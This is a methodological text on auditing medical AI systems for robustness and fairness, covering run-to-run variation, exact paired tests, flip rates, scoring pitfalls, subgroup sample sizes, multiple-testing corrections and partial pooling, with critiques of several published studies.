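A language model can give different answers to the same input, even at a temperature of zero. Xia ran each version three times at this setting. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95.1% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 93.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon in 92.0%, GPT-6.2 Sol in 79.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 flash in 58.0%.

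When Xia compared Gemini's answers to the neutral and low-education versions, the wording of the main diagnosis differed in 22 of 400 cases, or 5.5%. When Gemini answered the same input three times, at least one answer differed in 8% of cases. If exactly one of the three differed each time, two answers chosen at random would differ in about 5.3% of cases. Gemini's diagnosis therefore changed about as often when the patient's style changed as when the input stayed the same.

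An auditor who ran each version once could have blamed all 22 differences on the patient's style. Gabriel and Yusuf ran each version once, also at a temperature of zero. Their models had to choose one of three labels, which probably made the answers steadier than free text, but this can't be checked without repeat runs.

Another approach is to subtract the model's run-to-run variation. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues measured how often a model's advice changed when they resubmitted the original message and how often it changed when they altered the message, then reported the difference between the two rates.

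Xia averaged the three answers about each of the 400 patients before comparing styles, because repeating a case doesn't add patients to the sample. Treating the answers as 1,200 independent results would have made the estimates look more precise than they were.

### The exact paired test

Gabriel and Yusuf tested Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, and NatLAS, a Nigerian model. Each model classified patients as having COVID-19, another pneumonia or neither. In Pidgin, Llama's accuracy fell from 80% to 65% and NatLAS's from 85% to 55%. Gabriel and Yusuf describe the drops as significant but report no statistical test.

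A suitable test is the exact McNemar test, which compares two sets of answers to the same cases. A case is lost if the model is right in English and wrong in Pidgin, and gained if it is wrong in English and right in Pidgin. The test ignores all other cases, because they don't favour either language. If language makes no difference, a loss is as likely as a gain, like heads and tails. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

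p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the total number of lost and gained cases, m is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. If the two counts are equal, p is 1.

Gabriel and Yusuf did not publish the counts of lost and gained cases, but their percentages are enough to work them out. Llama had 16 correct answers in English and 13 in Pidgin, and its diagnosis changed in three cases. All three changes must therefore have been losses, so p = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25.

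NatLAS went from 17 correct answers to 11, and its diagnosis changed in ten cases. It had only three wrong answers in English, so at most three of the ten changes could have started from a wrong answer. Only two combinations fit. Either seven correct answers became wrong, one wrong answer became correct and two wrong answers changed to different wrong answers, or eight correct answers became wrong and two wrong answers became correct. The counts and p-values in this table were calculated for this reference.

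| Model and version | Correct in English | Correct in this version | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Pidgin | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, Yoruba-inflected English | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| NatLAS, Pidgin | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 | 0.07 or 0.11 |
| NatLAS, Yoruba-inflected English | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |

None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. That doesn't show the models are safe in Pidgin, because the test was too small to detect anything but a very large loss. Even a model that lost five of the 20 cases and gained none would have had a p-value of 0.06. Llama lost 3 of 20, a share with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. If it had lost cases at the same rate over 60 vignettes, with no gains, the p-value would have been 0.004.

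All four comparisons went in the same direction, which is a reason to run a larger test. But they are weaker evidence than four separate studies, because they all used the same 20 cases and each model's two comparisons used the same English answers.

Gabriel and Yusuf also describe a "localisation paradox", because the Nigerian model, NatLAS, lost more accuracy in Pidgin than the general-purpose model, Llama. They suggest that NatLAS's training data came mainly from formal writing. But NatLAS had only two fewer correct answers in Pidgin than Llama, and their list of the languages it supports (Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English) does not include Pidgin, which about 120 million people speak.

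### What a flip rate leaves out

The perturbation flip rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after a change:

flip rate = correct answers that became wrong / answers that were originally correct

Shen and colleagues used it in their 240-case test. In 40 of those cases, the patient's story conflicted with the clinical findings, as when a man denied drinking although blood tests pointed to alcohol damage. The table shows the results for these 40 cases.

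| Model | Correct at first | Lost | Gained | Flip rate | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 27% | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 6% | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 10% | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 15% | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 5% | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 28 | 14 | 6 | 50% | 20 |

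Shen and colleagues emphasise GPT-5's high flip rate and suggest that its training made it too willing to agree with patients. But the flip rate counts only the nine answers that changed from right to wrong, and leaves out the five that changed from wrong to right. GPT-5's score fell by four cases, while Qwen3-Max's fell by six despite a much lower flip rate. The exact paired test on GPT-5's changes gives a p-value of 0.42. Random variation alone will produce some flips, so an auditor should report both kinds of change, along with the flip rate when the identical case is run again.

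A low flip rate can be misleading too. The compressed version of Qwen3-32B, which stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory, had the lowest flip rate in the table. But it did badly in other parts of the test, which involved picking out clinical facts from rambling or emotional accounts. Its extraction score for rambling accounts was 1.06, against 4.98 for GPT-5. Shen and colleagues compare its low flip rate to a blood test in advanced liver disease, which can return to normal because too few liver cells are left to leak enzymes.

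The comparison is only partly convincing. The compressed model did badly on another task, but its judgments here were both stable and mostly right. After the change, 37 of 40 were correct, compared with 29 for GPT-5. The warning still applies to a model that calls every case urgent, because its answer would never change, however badly it interpreted the case.

The test also does not show that compression caused the poor extraction, because Shen and colleagues compared the compressed model with Qwen3-Max, a different model, and did not test the uncompressed Qwen3-32B. Their extraction score is hard to interpret because, by the published formula, a perfect answer 99 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) would score 0.5, yet the reported averages go above 6.

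### A large test that found little effect

Xia's study is much larger than either of these. It presented 400 cases in six styles and two languages to eight models, with three runs of each version per model, for a total of 115,200 answers. The styles were neutral, very polite, low education, anxious, dialectal and high health literacy. This table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six styles for the five models in Xia's main analysis.

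| Model | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% to 99.1% | 98.0% to 98.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5% to 98.2% | 98.4% to 99.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7% to 97.8% | 97.2% to 97.7% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0% to 95.8% | 93.9% to 95.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3% to 94.0% | 92.2% to 94.3% |

No model's accuracy varied by as much as three percentage points. This is strong evidence that these styles did not greatly reduce accuracy on these cases, but Xia's wider claim that style has no effect needs some qualification.

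Xia set an equivalence margin of three points, treating any smaller difference in accuracy as unimportant. A result shows equivalence only if its whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. For five combinations of model and style, all involving GPT-6.2 Sol or Qwen4-Max, the interval extended beyond the margin by up to 1.83 points, so the study did not establish equivalence for them.

The cases were also easy. They described common conditions with typical symptoms and gave the hospital department. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only four to eight errors per 400 cases in Chinese, whatever the style. Xia acknowledges that the result applies only to cases like these with complete information. Testing harder cases could show whether an unusual description matters when the diagnosis is less obvious.

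"Complete" meant that the models received the patient's sex, age band, department, type of visit, main complaint and history of the current illness, but not the past medical history or the physical examination. They could still diagnose nearly every patient, which is another sign that the cases were straightforward.

Xia left three unstable models out of the main analysis, but their results are a useful check. Accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 84.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 flash, 63.2% to 65.6% for Gemma 3 4B and 54.1% to 57.5% for MedGemma 1.5 4B. Random variation tends to average out over 400 cases, so these figures are still informative. MedGemma's accuracy hardly fell, though it could have fallen much further.

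### When scoring counts words instead of meaning

Xia also used the data to show how a poor scoring method can create a false result. Xia measured the share of keywords from the list of clinical facts that appeared in each answer. The share was 37.1% for the neutral style and 30.3% for the low-education style, a difference of 6.85 points (95% confidence interval 6.18 to 7.50) that chance could not plausibly explain. Taken at face value, it would mean that models lose clinical information when a patient sounds less educated.

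Most of the loss came from the main symptom, whose share dropped from 40.4% to 10.7%. The models had tended to repeat the patient's own words, such as "heavy pressure", which did not match the medical terms on the list. The high-literacy versions were about 41% longer than the neutral ones, but they used medical terms and showed no loss. The measure was also a poor choice because the prompt asked for diagnoses, next steps and warning signs, so a model had no particular reason to repeat every fact.

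Keyword scoring favours answers written in the same style as the keyword list. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval without removing this bias, so a false loss in performance looks more certain.

Xia recommends judging meaning instead, but the study's own measure of "semantic similarity" also counts words. For English, it divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words in both answers combined. For Chinese, it does the same with pairs of neighbouring characters. "Start aspirin today" and "stop aspirin today" share two words out of four and score 0.5. "Start aspirin today" and "begin aspirin immediately" share one word out of five and score 0.2, although they give nearly the same advice.

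By this measure, repeated answers to the same Chinese input had an average similarity of 0.640. Changing the style lowered the similarity by 0.004 to 0.016. Xia counted results as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.05, because 0.05 is about three times the width of the confidence interval around the repeat average. But that width shows how precisely Xia measured the average, and it would shrink with more cases. It doesn't show how much answers vary or how large a change would harm a patient.

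The intervals for the polite, anxious and dialectal styles all excluded zero, so those styles changed the wording slightly more than repetition alone did. This difference probably has no clinical importance, but the accuracy results are better evidence for Xia's conclusion than the similarity results are.

Even the accuracy scores depend on matching words. Xia counted an English diagnosis as correct if at least 60% of its words matched the reference, so "type 1 diabetes mellitus" would pass for "type 2 diabetes mellitus". Such scoring errors would probably affect all six styles in much the same way, but they could hide a change from one diagnosis to a similarly named one.

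A model can also change its tone without changing its advice. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared replies to patients who feared a brain aneurysm would burst with replies to patients who feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of replies to the first group and 40% to the second. It led with its recommendation in 4.5% and 30%, respectively. These differences would show up as large changes in word counts, so an auditor has to score the recommendation separately.

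Mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to another, can mislead in a similar way. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four models and 36 medical students whether patients could manage at home, should see a clinician or needed tests. They relied mainly on mutual information to conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students.

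Mutual information is low when nearly every patient gets the same answer. A model that answers no for 98% of patients scores about 0.10 even if its answers never change, while an equally consistent person who answers yes for half of them scores 0.69. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, so they would have scored low even if the changes to the cases had not affected them. Counting the recommendations lost and gained when the cases were changed would have been a fairer comparison.

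Ideally, clinicians judge whether two answers give the same diagnosis without knowing which version of the case produced which answer. This is slow, so auditors often have a language model do most of the scoring. Shen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and had two clinicians score 48 answers from each tested model as a check. Agreement was good, at 0.78 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But Claude also received the case text, so it could distinguish an emotional version from a neutral one even without labels.

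### Languages with less training data

Xia compared two languages that have plenty of text for training models. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages. Its 28,800 questions are based mainly on health information that professionals had translated for the American website MedlinePlus. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and native speakers checked a sample in each language.

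The team grouped the languages by how much training text exists for them. The group with the most text included English, Chinese and Arabic, the middle group was Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, and the group with the least was Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. On average across all tasks, models did best in the group with the most text and worst in the group with the least.

One task measured how often a model admitted that it was unsure instead of giving a wrong answer. Phi-4-mini, a small model, did so 90.7% of the time in the middle language group but only 24.5% in the low group. A model that seemed suitably cautious in Russian could therefore give confident wrong answers to a clinic in Somalia. The ranking of the groups varied by task, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at declining to answer questions about unfamiliar drugs in the low group than in the high group.

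*CLINIC* is less informative about whether language changes a diagnosis, because most of its questions concern general health information rather than individual patients. To test robustness, Ghosh and colleagues added misspellings, confusing abbreviations, mixed languages and distracting text, then measured how similar each new answer was to the model's original one. A model that repeats the same wrong answer therefore gets a high score. The similarity software may also work less well in Hausa than in English, which would create a gap in scores between languages even if the models were equally robust in both.

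An auditor can borrow the parallel translations but should write cases with a known diagnosis and score whether each answer is right. The auditor should also report results separately for each language, since an average over Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali could hide a failure in one of them.

### Why the studies disagree

Sample size explains part of the disagreement between the Nigerian and Shanghai audits. Gabriel and Yusuf used 20 cases, so one changed answer moves accuracy by five points, which is more than any model's accuracy varied across styles in Xia's study. Their estimates could easily be far too high or too low.

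The studies also tested different models. Gabriel and Yusuf used two small ones, while Xia's main analysis covered some of the strongest available in late 2026. Shen and colleagues found a similar divide between strong and small models when they put urgent symptoms into everyday language. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each kept 37 of 39 correct answers. The much smaller Qwen3-8B lost eight correct answers and gained one (p = 0.04, exact paired test).

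Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Xia's two smallest models had fairly steady accuracy across all six styles. The studies also changed the cases in different ways. In Shen and colleagues' example, the patient talks mostly about hair loss and first asks for treatment for it, so the rewrite adds a distraction as well as everyday language. Pidgin is a different language from English, not just another style. None of these studies tested a current frontier model in Pidgin, so Xia's results can't show whether one would be safe there.

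Robustness also depends on the kind of output being tested. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models that are now old, using messages from patients. They changed the tone, added typing errors or extra spaces, or swapped the patient's gender. On average, advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than when they reran the original message. Exclamations and emphatic words had the largest effect, at 12.9 points, compared with 7.8 points for swapping gender. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025), which Shen and colleagues cite, is also about bias in medical decisions more broadly.

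Overall accuracy on those messages did not change, but models more often told patients who needed care to stay at home, by about 4 points on average. A model could therefore name the same disease in every style and still give an anxious patient worse advice. Xia's models also suggested next steps and warning signs, but the accuracy figures cover only the leading diagnosis.

Xia's explanation is that style matters in conversation but not when a model receives all the information at once. Xia offers this in response to a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, *Impact of patient communication style on agentic AI-generated clinical advice in e-medicine*. According to Xia, that study found that a patient's style changed the advice from an AI agent that was interviewing the patient. An agent might ask an anxious patient different questions and so learn different facts. Xia adds that the study tested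 few styles and did not separate changes in diagnosis from changes in wording.

This is plausible, but it can't explain the Nigerian result, because Gabriel and Yusuf also gave their models each case all at once. *The Medium is the Message* provides further evidence against it. Gourabathina and colleagues tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, both as single case histories and as conversations with a simulated patient. Changing gender, spelling, spacing, exclamation marks and capital letters lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points in the single histories and 7.6 points in the conversations.

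Every change to the single histories lowered the score by 5 to 9 points, and putting the text in lower case lowered it exactly as much as swapping the patient's gender. Such similar losses from such different changes could mean that something else differed between the original and altered runs. The team also left out the emotional and uncertain styles for these cases because clinicians had written the histories, so the comparison covers small changes to the text and doesn't directly test Xia's explanation.

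A direct test would use the same models, cases and styles in two formats. In one, the model would receive the whole case at once. In the other, it would interview a simulated patient who knew the same facts but revealed each one only when asked. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots and found that style and emotion varied widely. They built a simulator that controls clinical content separately from emotion, conversational strategy and communication style, as this test requires.

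The auditor would record which facts the model obtained as well as its final diagnosis. If the model missed a heart attack only when the patient was anxious, the auditor could then see whether its questions had left out chest pain, or whether the patient had reported the pain and the model's diagnosis was still wrong.

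## Measuring whether a perturbation harms one group more than another

After altering the images or text, an auditor measures how much accuracy drops for each group. The drops are rarely equal, so the auditor needs to determine whether the perturbation really harms one group more. In a small group, chance alone can make a drop look twice as large as it is.

### The difference in drops

The difference in drops is the accuracy drop in one group minus the drop in a comparison group. For sensitivity, the auditor uses only patients who have the disease:

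drop = (lost − gained) / n

difference in drops = drop in group B − drop in group A

Here n is the number of diseased patients in the group. "Lost" and "gained" mean the same as in the exact paired test, so a lost patient is one whose disease the model detects only in the original input.

For specificity, the auditor makes the same calculation with healthy patients.

The difference in drops is separate from any gap that existed before the perturbation, as these three invented models show. Each cell gives either sensitivity before and after blurring or the gap between the groups in percentage points.

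| Model | Group A | Group B | Gap before | Gap after | Difference in drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, then 85% | 90%, then 80% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 90%, then 85% | 70%, then 65% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 90%, then 80% | 80%, then 75% | 10 | 5 | −5 |

The difference in drops equals the gap between the groups after the perturbation minus the gap before it. An auditor who tested model 2 only on blurred images would find a gap of 20 points and might blame the blur, although the gap was just as large without it. In model 3, blur harms group A more, but group B still gets worse results. An audit should therefore report both the original gap and the difference in drops.

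The answer can also depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. In model 2, both groups lose 5 points, but the share of missed patients rises by half in group A (from 10% to 15%) and by only a sixth in group B (from 30% to 35%). Points are usually the better choice because they show how many more patients are missed, which here is 5 for every 100 with the disease. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

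### A worked example

Suppose an auditor blurs the x-rays of 580 patients with a disease, 500 in group A and 80 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 80 |
| Detected on original images | 450 (90%) | 72 (90%) |
| Detected on blurred images | 425 (85%) | 64 (80%) |
| Lost | 35 | 10 |
| Gained | 10 | 2 |
| Drop | 5 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of the drop | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |

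The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one sample of patients to another. For a drop measured on the same patients, it is

SE(drop) = √[lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n] / n

For group B this gives √(12 − 64/80) / 80 = 0.042, or 4.2 points. The two groups contain different patients, so their squared standard errors add:

SE(difference) = √[SE(drop A)² + SE(drop B)²]

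The standard error is 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from −3.6 to 13.6 points. Group B's drop is twice as large as group A's, but the data fit a true difference of 13 points about as well as they fit a slightly smaller drop for group B. The result is inconclusive and does not show that blur affects both groups equally.

Using the same patients before and after blurring makes the estimate more precise. If the auditor had treated the original and blurred results as coming from different people, the interval would have run from −6.7 to 16.7.

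An auditor has to test the difference between the groups' drops directly, because testing each group separately and comparing the p-values can give the wrong answer. Suppose group B had lost seven patients and gained two. Its drop would be 6.3 points, larger than group A's, but the exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.18 for group B and less than 0.001 for group A, mainly because group A has more patients. An auditor who compared the p-values might then report that blur harms only group A.

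If an audit produces several results per patient, such as one for each of ten randomly blurred copies of an x-ray, the auditor should average each patient's results, as Xia did, then calculate the standard error from the variation between patients. The AUC has no simple count of lost and gained patients, so the auditor can use the bootstrap instead, which draws many new samples at random from the existing patients and recalculates the result each time. Each sample must keep a patient's original and altered results together.

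### How many patients a group needs

Published studies often don't report results by patient group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of 545 studies of radiology products, found results by sex, age or ethnicity in only 77.

To find out how many patients are enough, an auditor can start with the precision of a single sensitivity estimate. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest a 95% confidence interval no more than 10 points wide. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, that requires

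1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 patients with the disease

If 10% of patients have the disease, the auditor needs 1,390 patients from the group. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, a random sample needs about 27,800 patients.

The formula gives too small a sample when expected sensitivity is close to 100%. In one of Whittle and colleagues' examples, with an expected sensitivity of 98.8%, it gives a sample of only 19 patients with the outcome. Even if a model detected all 19, an exact 95% confidence interval would run from 82% to 100%. Whittle and colleagues warn that this kind of approximation is unreliable in small samples and for proportions near 0% or 100%, so an auditor should check the planned sample size with an exact method.

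Measuring calibration usually takes more patients than measuring sensitivity. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model for Covid-19 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues treat such rules only as a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size for the particular model and setting. For the Covid-19 model, they calculated that a study would need 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate.

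These totals are for a whole study, and an adequate total can still include very few patients from a small group. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives an example from the development of a model for acute kidney injury. The recommended minimum was 511 patients, but a random sample of that size would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes a method that allows a separate precision target for each minority group. The method can also find a sample size that is highly likely to meet the target, which is safer than one that meets it only on average.

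Even a very large study can have too few people with the disease to compare subgroups reliably. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used mammograms from 45,602 women in London to compare readings by two people with readings in which AI replaced the second person. Only 723 of the women had cancer, and 25 of the 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 women with cancer. When planning the study, the team estimated that it needed 200 women with cancer for an 80% chance of showing that AI reduced sensitivity by less than 5 percentage points.

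One subgroup was women whose mammograms came from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9% of the AI's training images. Sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI (interval −14.3 to 0), but only 35 of these women had cancer, so the difference amounts to two women. The figures fit two cancers found only without AI and none found only with it. The interval stops at zero because the team used a bootstrap, which can't produce a gain in sensitivity if the sample contains no cancers found only with AI. An exact paired test on the two missed cancers gives a p-value of 0.5.

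### The larger sample needed to compare drops

Measuring a difference in drops takes many more patients than measuring one sensitivity. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for an ordinary gap between two groups. An auditor can adapt them by replacing the variance of each group's performance with the variance of its drop. For groups of equal size,

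n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s²A + s²B) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference the auditor wants to detect, and s² is the variance of the drop across patients. This variance equals the share lost plus the share gained, minus the square of the drop. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

In the worked example, s² is 0.0875 for group A and 0.14 for group B. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 714 diseased patients in each group. If group B made up 5% of patients and 10% of patients had the disease, a random sample would need about 143,000 people.

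Adding patients to the larger group helps very little. With 500 diseased patients in group A, the auditor would need about 980 in group B, and about 440 even if group A were unlimited. Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the sample between groups in proportion to s, the square root of the measure's variance in each group. In this example, 56% of the patients should come from group B.

The auditor can also start from the sample size and calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the planned test has a good chance of detecting. With 500 diseased patients in one group, 80 in the other and 80% power, it is about 12 points, so an audit of that size would be unlikely to detect a 5-point difference.

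To use these formulas, the auditor has to guess how many patients the model will lose and gain. Singh and colleagues suggest running a small pilot study. They warn that using the pilot to plan the main study can bias the final estimate, and recommend combining the data from both.

Some groups are too small for any result to be convincing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the outcomes in a group of a given size must be before a test can detect a disparity. Paired tests of a perturbation have a similar limit. A group with only five diseased patients can never give a significant result, even if the perturbation makes the model miss all five.

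### A group with nine diabetes patients

In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) show what happens when a group is this small. They tried to make a diabetes model fairer to different age groups by training a network so that a second network can't easily work out a patient's age group from the first network's internal calculations. They compared this model with an ordinary statistical model on the same patients, so the comparison has the same structure as a perturbation test.

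The data covered 768 women, 154 of them in the main test set. Only 13 women in that test set were over 50, and nine of them had diabetes. The ordinary model detected five of the nine cases and the new one detected seven, so a difference of two women raised sensitivity in this group by 22 points. Among women under 30, the new model detected nine of 16 cases instead of ten. The gap between the best and worst age groups therefore grew from 10 points to 22, although the net changes in these two groups totalled three patients.

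The change in the over-50 group was 28 points better than the change in the under-30 group. At its narrowest, if no other patient's result changed, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −1 to 58 points.

Yata and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other random splits of the data into training and test sets. Each test set contained 9 to 13 women over 50 with diabetes. The average gap between age groups was 32.8 points for the ordinary model and 30.3 for the new one, but the standard deviations were 28.1 and 27.1. The new model had a smaller gap than the ordinary model in three of the five splits, a larger gap in one and the same gap in the other.

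The group with the lowest sensitivity also changed between the main test and the five repeats. With the ordinary model, women over 50 had the lowest sensitivity in the main test, at 56%, but the highest average sensitivity in the repeats, at 74%. An auditor who saw only the main test would have looked for a problem in the wrong age group.

Yata and colleagues recommend repeating the division, which shows how unstable the results are. But it can't substitute for more patients, because every test set comes from the same 81 women over 50.

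### The worst of many groups

Auditors often search for the group with the worst result, but some group will look bad by chance even if the model works equally well for all of them. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 diseased patients. The lowest measured sensitivity will average about 81.5%, and the highest about 97%. The auditor would typically see a gap of more than 15 points where no real difference exists.

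The same thing happens with drops. If blur truly lowers performance by 5 points in every group, and turns correct results wrong and wrong results correct at the same rates as in group A, the largest of the 20 measured drops will average about 13 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all the common summaries of differences between groups that they examined, including the gap between the best and worst, exaggerate the true differences. Random variation within each group adds to the spread between groups, and the exaggeration grows when an auditor divides the same patients into more groups. A model could therefore appear to treat speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age bands simply because the language groups are smaller.

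The usual bootstrap interval doesn't correct for random variation between groups. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100 groups of 50 people and the same true accuracy in every group. The 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, because the original data already contain random variation and resampling adds more.

Their remedy starts with a subtraction:

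true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

In the example with 20 groups, the squared standard error is 0.9 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.0018. The observed variance also averages 0.0018, so the corrected estimate is about zero. For a bootstrap interval, Lum and colleagues subtract a larger amount to allow for the resampling. When true accuracy differed between groups, intervals corrected this way contained the true value in 93% to 95% of simulations, compared with 10% to 15% without any correction.

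The corrected variance shows whether groups differ overall, but not which group is harmed more. To check a group whose result looks suspicious, the auditor needs new cases from that group.

### Remedies and their costs

**Enriched sampling.** Instead of taking a random sample of 27,800 people, an auditor can search hospital records for 139 diseased patients from the group. Warren and colleagues concluded that studies of ethnic groups need enriched datasets as well as representative ones. The main risk is that the extra cases differ from the others, for example because they come from another hospital or have more obvious disease, in which case the original gap may be misleading. The difference in drops is less vulnerable because it compares each patient with themselves, but blur may still do less harm to obvious cases.

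Comparing fewer groups, chosen in advance, leaves more of the sample for each comparison but little or no evidence about the other groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patients on whom clinical models disagree, illustrates this trade-off. Its clearest result came from a broad group of patients with heart diagnoses, while its estimates for smaller combinations within that group were less certain.

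Testing perturbations also multiplies the number of comparisons. Five perturbations at six strengths, with four comparisons between groups, make 120 tests. To limit the main comparisons, an auditor can name one perturbation at one realistic strength as the main test and present the rest as exploratory.

**Correction for multiple tests.** If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. To keep the same power, the auditor would need about 90% more patients for 20 tests, or about 33% more for three.

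The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as significant. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, this method flags three results and Bonferroni flags two. Bonferroni is a better choice before accusing a product of harming a particular group, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for leads to follow up.

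Warren and colleagues made no correction for their subgroups, but they labelled the analysis exploratory and warned about false positives.

**Partial pooling.** A model can borrow information from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. *SureMap* (2024) describes the two extremes. Using only a group's own average is unbiased but unreliable when the group is small. Giving every group the overall average is much more stable but hides real differences. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

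pooled drop = w × group's own drop + (1 − w) × average drop

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true drops across groups, and SE is the standard error of this group's drop. Suppose the average drop is 5 points and τ is 3 points. Group B in the worked example has a drop of 10 points and a standard error of 4.2, so w is 0.34 and the pooled drop is 6.7 points. A larger group's pooled drop would be closer to its observed drop.

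Pooling pulls unusual groups towards the average, which is a drawback in an audit meant to find them. If blur really does cause a 10-point drop for group B, the pooled figure understates the harm. Pooling also needs enough groups to estimate τ, so it doesn't help much when there are only two. The auditor should show the unpooled results too.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses patient characteristics to share information between groups, and reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 people. A simple model of this kind might estimate that blur lowers performance by 3 extra points for older patients and 4 extra points for patients with portable x-rays. It would then predict a drop of 7 extra points for older patients with portable x-rays, even if the data included very few of them. But the prediction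 would be too low if the combination caused an additional problem, as sepsis combined with respiratory failure appeared to do in Subbaswamy and colleagues' study. Checking the model's fit can reveal such a problem, though this check also has little power in a tiny group.

### KAISEN: testing the audit itself

An audit may find no significant difference because the model is fair, because the group was too small or because the test measured the wrong thing. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) examines whether an audit's output reveals which of these is true. The researchers built an audit pipeline and ran it on invented patients, so they knew what problems the data contained. The results describe how the audit behaves and don't estimate disparities among real patients.

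The simulation covered 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, such as income, race and language. Each simulated cohort had 12,000 patients per disease. The main measure was the largest gap between any two groups in either sensitivity or the false-alarm rate. Roy and colleagues tested 240 combinations of disease and characteristic, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They also calculated a minimum detectable effect for each characteristic from the number of diseased patients in its smallest group. The table shows some of the results, with gaps and effects in percentage points.

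| Characteristic | Average largest gap | Diseased patients in smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation | 54 | 7 | 67 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Language | 14 | 80 | 20 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70 | 3 | 102 | not tested |

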